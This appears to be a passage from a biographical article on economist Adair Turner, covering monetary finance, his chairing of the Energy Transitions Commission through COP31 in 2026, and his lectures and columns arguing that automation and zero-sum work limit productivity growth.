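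The first of these complaints was strong in 2015, when Britain could borrow for ten years at around 2% and so could have paid for a large stimulus without breaking any taboo.

No large central bank adopted Turner's scheme openly. During the pandemic in 2020, governments borrowed heavily while central banks bought huge quantities of their bonds, and Turner wrote that monetary finance had in effect arrived. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. Energy prices explain much of that, so the episode does not prove that the policy fails. It supports Borio's point about cost, because the Bank of England had to pay interest on the reserves it had created, and the Treasury has covered the Bank's losses since 2022.

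### The Energy Transitions Commission

Turner's other main post since the FSA has been at the Energy Transitions Commission (ETC), which studies how the world could reach net-zero emissions by mid-century. It depends on persuading governments and companies, and unlike the Committee on Climate Change, it has no statutory role. The consultancy Systemiq hosts it.

The Energy Transitions Commission's *Who we are* lists about 50 commissioners. They include executives from the oil and gas companies Shell and Petronas, the steelmakers ArcelorMittal and Tata Steel, the banks HSBC and Barclays, and Heathrow Airport. Others come from environmental organisations such as the World Resources Institute and RMI, an American clean-energy research group. The economist Nicholas Stern is also a member.

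Sources differ on Turner's time as chair. In December 2025 the Energy Transitions Commission (2025) credited him with leading it "for the past decade", which suggests he started in 2015 or 2016. An undated earlier membership list names him as co-chair, while later biographies describe him as the only chair. Since early 2026 he has shared the post with Jules Kortenhorst, a former Dutch member of parliament who used to run RMI.

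### Heavy industry and transport

The commission became known for *Mission Possible* (2018), a study of cement, steel, plastics, lorries, shipping and aviation. Many climate plans had left these sectors for later, but the commission concluded that they could reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2060 at a cost of less than 0.5% of world output.

These sectors are difficult because electricity cannot simply replace the fuel. Steelmakers use coal to remove oxygen from iron ore as well as to produce heat, and limestone releases carbon dioxide when a cement kiln heats it. Batteries are too heavy for long flights. Alternatives include hydrogen for steel, carbon capture for cement and ammonia fuel for ships, but most cost more.

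In *Keeping global warming below 2°C*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Turner (2026) showed how much the extra cost of clean materials and shipping would raise prices for consumers. Clean cement costs about 80% more than ordinary cement, which adds 30% to the price of concrete but only 2% to the price of a building. Clean ammonia, used to make fertiliser, costs 75% more and adds 0.7% to the price of bread, or about a penny on a £1.40 loaf. Shipping costs would more than double, but a T-shirt would cost only 0.7% more.

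These figures are based on the assumption that every producer passes on the full cost. A cement company that charges 80% more than its competitors will lose its customers, even if the difference matters little to someone buying a flat. Turner therefore wants a carbon price, which would make the polluting version more expensive too.

Construction has been slow without such a price. The same lecture included a November 2025 count of 1,001 clean industrial projects worldwide. Of these, 857 had only been announced, 62 had reached a final investment decision and 82 were operating. More than half of the operating projects were aluminium plants, most of which predate the push for clean industry. One was a cement plant, and none made steel. The commission was probably right about what is technically possible, but few companies had a reason to pay for it in 2018, and few do now.

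Turner also argued that cutting emissions from home heating is politically harder than cutting them from shipping. Cleaner ships would slightly raise what each buyer of imported goods pays, whereas a household replacing its gas boiler faces a large bill at once.

### The findings of 2026 and the COP31 summit

In September 2026 the Energy Transitions Commission (2026) published its annual *Energy Transition Monitor*. The commission found that clean electricity could remove about 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power generation and road transport. Removing the remaining 40%, from sources such as industrial heat, aviation, shipping and farming, requires technology that is more expensive or still at an early stage.

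Renewables supplied 99% of the growth in the world's electricity generation in 2025. Emissions still did not fall, because electricity provides only about a fifth of the energy people and companies use. Clean power met 40% of the rise in total energy demand, and fossil fuels met the rest. Slow grid connections are also delaying new projects, with roughly 2,300 gigawatts waiting to connect in the United States alone.

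Turner said on BBC radio that some of the results were much better than expected and others were bad. "There are some areas where the 2020s have been a disaster," he said, giving deforestation as an example (Shales, 2026, *Where the Energy Transition Is Working and Where It Has Stalled*). His best estimate was that the world was heading for 2.5°C of warming by 2100. About two years earlier, he had told Elmon and Wilkinson in *Lord Adair Turner on Leadership* that warming could probably still stay below 2°C. The two figures are compatible because the higher one assumes that policy does not improve.

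The *Monitor* lists data centres among the causes of rising energy demand, alongside cooling and heavy industry. In the United States, data-centre operators account for half of all new clean-energy contracts, but they are also driving the largest increase in new fossil-fuel power capacity. The commission gives no separate figure for AI.

On 6 November 2026, shortly before the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, 30 of the commissioners wrote to the summit's president, Murat Kurum, and its president of negotiations, Chris Bowen. They asked governments to make clean electrification the "single most important priority" and to put heavy industry at the centre of the summit's outcome. They also warned of 2.6°C of warming if governments added no new support and companies adopted clean technology only once it was competitive on cost. Sustainability Online's *Current climate policies leave world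 on course for 2.6°C, says ETC* (2026) quotes Turner as accepting that running coal plants less, cleaning up industry and cutting methane would often raise costs, but by far less than the damage unchecked warming would cause.

The summit ended on 22 November without agreement on its main text, the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. However, countries representing about half of the world economy backed a pledge, which the commission had supported with analysis, to raise electricity's share of final energy use from 23% to 35% by 2035. The pledge does not require the electricity to be clean, so in theory a country could meet it by burning more gas. Kortenhorst told Shales (2026), in *After the COP31 Collapse, the ETC Pins Hopes on Coalitions*, that including the word "clean" might have won more support.

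### How independent is it?

Many commissioners work for companies with money at stake in the energy transition. Shell and Petronas sell oil and gas, while Octopus Energy, Schneider Electric and the wind-turbine maker Envision gain when countries electrify. Turner himself has advised two companies whose heads are commissioners, Envision and the Indian renewable energy company ReNew. The British Institute of Energy Economics publicly listed both roles when it announced a lecture by him in 2024.

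Turner told Elmon and Wilkinson that he seeks consensus among the members, but "not lowest-common-denominator consensus". The commission's staff wrote the *Monitor*, which carries a notice that members may not agree with every finding. The staff can therefore criticise coal and methane emissions without every company's approval, but a company's membership does not show that it supports the conclusions.

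There is little sign that the oil companies have softened the commission's forecasts. Its 2.6°C figure comes from the research firm BloombergNEF, whose chief executive is a commissioner, but the International Energy Agency's estimates for 2100 are similar, at 2.5°C or 2.9°C depending on which policies it counts. Members' interests may have more influence on the recommendations. Long-term contracts for renewable power and guaranteed buyers for clean steel may be good policy, but they would also benefit companies represented on the commission.

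### His posts in 2026

Turner remains co-chair of the ETC, a senior fellow at INET and a crossbencher in the House of Lords. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, lists him as a trustee. Innovation Zero's *Lord Adair Turner*, a conference biography online in August 2026, lists him as chair of the insurer Chubb Europe and of OakNorth, a British bank that lends to small and medium-sized companies. He joined OakNorth's board in 2015 and became chairman in 2023. The biography also lists him as a board member of AESC Japan, which makes batteries for electric cars, and an adviser to Watershed, whose software measures businesses' carbon emissions.

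## How he came to write about automation

Turner's writing about automation grew out of his work on economic growth. In October 2010, while chairing the FSA and the climate committee, he gave the Lionel Robbins Memorial Lectures at the London School of Economics, which MIT Press published in 2012 as *Economics After the Crisis*. He argued that rich countries should stop treating faster growth as their main aim, and that some well-paid work only moves income from one person to another. Over the next eight years he applied both ideas to automation.

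### The Robbins lectures

In the slides for the first lecture, *Economic Growth, Human Welfare and Inequality* (2010), Turner challenged the argument that free markets allocate resources efficiently, efficiency brings growth, growth makes people happier, and inequality is acceptable because it helps growth. He doubted that growth makes people happier. In Japan, for example, average income rose several times over in a matter of decades, but people were hardly more satisfied with their lives.

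He offered three explanations. People buy fashion and brands partly for status, which not everyone can gain at once. They also compete for things in fixed supply, such as houses in the best streets, so a general rise in incomes mostly raises their prices. Some goods also become less enjoyable as more people can afford them, as cars do when the roads fill up.

The evidence is more mixed than the Japanese figures suggest. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that satisfaction rises by a similar amount with each doubling of income, even in rich countries. If they are right, growth still makes people in rich countries happier, but an extra £1,000 raises their satisfaction much less than it would for people in poor countries.

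Turner took his second idea from the economist Roger Bootle's *The Trouble with Markets* (2009). Bootle called work "creative" if it increases the total income available for people to consume, and "distributive" if it wins income at the expense of others. This distinction could apply to any profession, while Turner's "socially useless" remark had been about finance. Turner listed highly paid distributive work among the causes of soaring top incomes.

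### Four years of columns

Turner brought technology into his argument in 2014 with "The High-Tech, High-Touch Economy", a newspaper column that the World Economic Forum reprinted as *The surprising link between technology and the price of land* (2014). He observed that software companies need little capital and few workers. CFA Institute's *Lord Adair Turner Cites Technology as a Driver of Inequality* (2014), a summary of his writing that year, notes that General Motors employed more people than Microsoft, Google and Facebook combined.

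In the column, Turner expected people to spend more of their income on things that software cannot reproduce, such as fashion, personal service and well-located land. He was also studying the price of such land for his book on debt. He expected jobs to grow fastest in work that machines could not yet do. He had predicted a shift towards face-to-face services in *Just Capital*, but now he stressed that most of these jobs, such as nursing aide and kitchen worker, paid badly.

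In *The skills delusion* (2016), Turner challenged the usual view that better education is the answer to low pay, arguing that a modern economy needs remarkably few skilled people to run some of its most important sectors. He still wanted everyone to have a good education, because it helps people live satisfying lives. To reduce inequality, he proposed higher minimum wages, income support that does not depend on what a person can earn, and generous public services.

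In his July 2017 column "Is Productivity Growth Becoming Irrelevant?", Turner considered how the connection between productivity and human welfare might change over time. Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. In Britain it was about the same as in 2007, according to a summary of the column in the blog post *Thinking About Low Productivity Growth And Human Welfare Growth* (2017).

He brought these arguments together in a lecture at Azim Premji University in Bangalore in October 2017. He gave a later version, *Capitalism in the age of robots*, at Johns Hopkins University in Washington on 10 April 2018. It remains his fullest statement on automation.

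### "When, not if"

Turner starts the lecture by claiming that machines will eventually be able to do almost all the work people are now paid for. He took part of the case from *The Second Machine Age* (2014) by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles 32 times in 48 years, which multiplies it by 4.3 billion. Another 48 years at the same rate would multiply it by 4.3 billion again. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, and with machine learning, programmers don't have to write out every movement needed to lay a brick or sew a shirt.

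Turner took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) the argument that machines will at some point match human intelligence and then quickly exceed it. He guessed that near-total automation was 50 to 100 years away.

Turner took his dates for automation largely from *A Future that Works* (2017), a report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of his old firm. In its scenarios, machines become technically able to do nearly all existing work around mid-century. Employers take longer to adopt them, so near-complete automation of today's jobs arrives between 2060 and 2100.

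Turner appears to have misstated a percentage in the lecture. He said that current technology could automate 51% of the hours Americans spend on predictable physical work, but his slides, *Capitalism in an Age of Robots* (2018), give McKinsey's figure as 81%. The 51% is probably the share of all working hours spent on the three most automatable kinds of work on the same slide: predictable physical tasks (18%), collecting data (17%) and processing data (16%).

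The slip understates his case. The lecture's figures for management do match the slide. Weighting the slide's seven categories by hours gives an estimate that machines could already do about 46% of all work. Turner rounded this kind of estimate to 50%.

### Farmers and servants

Turner tried to explain why productivity was growing so slowly when automation was advancing so quickly. The economist Robert Solow had pointed out a similar puzzle in 1987, when computers were spreading through offices without any visible effect on productivity statistics. Turner argued that total productivity depends on what displaced workers do next as well as on the machines that displaced them.

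He illustrated this with an imaginary economy of 100 farmers who produce 100 units of food. Their productivity doubles, so 50 farmers can feed everyone. In the usual account of economic growth, the other 50 go to work in factories and produce goods worth another 100 units. Total output doubles, and it can double again when the factories improve.

Suppose instead that the remaining farmers own the land, keep the gains and want servants rather than washing machines. The 50 displaced workers become servants, whose work is worth one unit each, so output rises to 150. When farm productivity doubles again, 25 more people become servants, and output rises only to 175.

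| | Farmers | Servants | Total output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| After one doubling | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50% |
| After two | 25 | 75 | 175 | 16.7% |
| After three | 12.5 | 87.5 | 187.5 | 7.1% |

Output never passes 200, however productive the farmers become, because food stays at 100 units and 100 people cannot provide more than 100 units of service. Turner credited the idea to the economist William Baumol, who published it in 1967. If five of the displaced workers become artists who earn twice as much as farmers, output after the first doubling is 165 instead of 150, but growth still fades if nobody can automate painting or singing.

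The ceiling exists only if each servant's work stays at one unit and machines never take it over. That is hard to reconcile with Turner's belief that machines will eventually be able to do nearly everything. He suggested that human service might survive anyway, because some customers prefer it and poor people may have to work for very little.

The result also depends on who owns the land. If all 100 farmers shared the gains equally, they might work half as long, and output per hour would double each time.

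Turner thought something like the servant economy had existed before. When people in the Middle East took up farming 8,000 to 10,000 years ago, the surplus food supported priests, artists, temple builders and huge numbers of servants. Productivity then stagnated for thousands of years. He did not expect an exact repeat, because modern science keeps leading to improvements in other kinds of work.

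### Lawyers and street sweepers

In another version of the example, 25 of the displaced farmers become criminals and 25 become police. National accounts generally leave out crime and value public services at cost. If each police officer costs one unit, measured output therefore rises from 100 to 125, although nobody has more to eat.

Turner used Bootle's idea of distributive work to introduce his own broader term, zero-sum activity. His list included divorce lawyers, tax accountants and the officials who pursue their clients, advertisers, lobbyists, much of financial trading, and financial regulators. He thought many jobs were partly zero-sum. A university course may teach something valuable and also help one graduate get ahead of another.

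Automation affects competitive work differently from work like street sweeping. Turner told The Independent in late 2018 that a perfect street-sweeping machine would leave nobody employed as a street sweeper, because people want only so much sweeping. But a lawyer wants to beat the lawyer on the other side, so he said the result is "just a more intense fight" if both have software that reads every previous case.

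This explains why demand for legal work might not fall, but it does not guarantee jobs for lawyers. In the lecture, Turner assumed that computers would support human judgment, and he accepted that junior lawyers might lose the work of searching through cases. If a machine's judgment became better than a lawyer's, clients could continue their disputes with fewer lawyers or none.

He also worked out how much zero-sum work could slow growth. In his example, every activity becomes 2% more productive each year, while zero-sum work grows from 20% to 30% of the economy over 25 years. The share of work that produces things people want to consume falls from 80% to 70%, so the supply of those things grows by only 1.46% a year. If half of zero-sum work counts towards GDP, measured growth is 1.77%.

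GDP counts only half in this example because of an accounting convention. A divorce lawyer's fee counts in full as household spending, but a company's legal bill is a cost of making what it sells, so it isn't counted separately.

### Income and the poorer countries

Turner did not predict mass unemployment in rich countries, because he thought someone would find a use for people's labour if they had to work to live and wages could fall far enough. He worried that many of these jobs would pay very little while landowners, successful software companies and a few stars became extremely rich.

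He therefore wanted heavier taxes on property, capital gains and inheritance, shorter patents and copyrights, and better pay for carers. He thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was right in principle but not a complete solution, because it would not give people the self-respect that comes from work and would buy much less in London than in a cheap town. He thought affordable housing and good public services might help people more.

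He was more worried about poor countries. Japan, South Korea and China had grown rich by first exporting goods made with cheap labour, and automation could stop other countries from doing the same. His example was an Adidas factory in Bavaria where 160 workers were to make 500,000 pairs of shoes a year. He calculated that if Adidas automated the rest of its production to the same degree, the roughly one million jobs in its supply chain could fall by over 90%.

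In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close the factory in that example, along with its American counterpart, and use the technology at suppliers in Asia. Automation may still reduce factory jobs in poor countries, but in this case production did not move back to rich countries.

### How much work is zero-sum?

In August 2018 Turner returned to the argument in *The Zero-Sum Economy*. The anthropologist David Graeber had recently argued that up to 30% of all work consists of "bullshit jobs" that produce nothing of real value. Turner thought Graeber's focus on bored, demotivated workers missed the main problem. A charity fundraiser may love the job and do it brilliantly, yet only take donations away from another good cause.

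According to the column, management and administration accounted for 17.6% of American jobs and 30% of pay. Finance and business services had grown from 15% to 18% of jobs over 20 years.

The first pair of figures came from the management writers Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini. They drew a more hopeful conclusion, arguing that productivity could rise sharply if companies cut unnecessary management. Some economists similarly believe that more competitive markets would eliminate much distributive work.

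Turner replied that such reforms could help a little. He favoured changes to American compensation law, for example, and thought a tax on financial trading might be useful. But he argued that people will always compete for status and disagree about who should get what, and that as machines take over other work they will have more time to do both.

Turner's account of human motives is plausible, but the figures do not show how much zero-sum work there is or how fast it is growing, because management and business services also include people who schedule hospital shifts or repair computer systems. Turner acknowledged that the zero-sum share is "inherently difficult" to measure.

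### His account of the change

Later that year, Turner told The Independent that every politician was wrong to make faster productivity growth the priority. "Ten years ago I said precisely the opposite," he added, and he would certainly not have made the argument while running the CBI. He accepted that the macroeconomic case was unproven, and said it was sometimes useful to throw "something deliberately provocative into the pond".

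He also said that advising OakNorth had influenced his view of how quickly automation was eliminating jobs. That work cannot explain his doubts about growth, because he joined the bank in 2015, five years after the Robbins lectures. Richard Murphy, an accountant who heard him speak in Cambridge, wrote on his blog, Tax Research UK, that Turner's views changed most after 2008. The timing suggests that the financial crisis influenced them more than OakNorth did.

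Turner included himself in his criticism of zero-sum work, saying in the Johns Hopkins lecture that it had taken up a significant part of his career and that "much of my income and wealth" came from it. He called many such jobs admirable and thought a free society could not do without them, so he did not want people to abandon them.

### Since the arrival of generative AI

Turner returned to the subject in a February 2025 column, more than two years after the launch of ChatGPT. In it, he called the hope that AI would produce a sustained rise in measured growth "probably a delusion" (Turner, 2025). He argued that lawyers and marketing departments would use AI against one another, and that many of its benefits would be nearly free. His example of such a benefit, which he had also used in 2018, was a drug that gives everyone 100 years of healthy life. Once the patent expires and automated factories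 make the drug, it costs almost nothing and accounts for almost none of GDP.

He had been more careful in his 2018 lecture, where he explained that real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes, may rise a great deal if statisticians fully record the fall in the drug's price. How much AI adds to measured growth therefore depends partly on how well they record such price falls.

In the column, Turner also claims that no earlier wave of information technology had measurably affected medium-term growth. But the economist Diane Coyle (2026), in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, says that broadband internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. That boom was over within a decade, so whether Turner's claim holds depends on what "medium-term" means.

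Coyle also reports three scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, in which the economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. Turner could be right in the first, but several years of growth at either of the higher rates would prove him wrong.

In the House of Lords, Turner seems to have concentrated on climate policy. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Turner of Ecchinswell Alert Sample* lists only one speech by him between July 2022 and April 2025, on the cost of reaching net zero.

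His guess of 50 to 100 years put near-total automation between 2068 and 2118. As of late 2026, AI agents can complete programming work that would take an expert a day or longer, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. General-purpose robots are less advanced. McKinsey's 2017 figures had suggested that physical work would be automated first, with machines able to do 81% of predictable physical work but only 18% of work that requires expertise.

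The guess of 50 years now looks much too long for desk work, but it is more plausible for building, cleaning and care work. Turner's warning about skills has become stronger, because in 2018 he assumed that a small number of very clever people would still write all the code.
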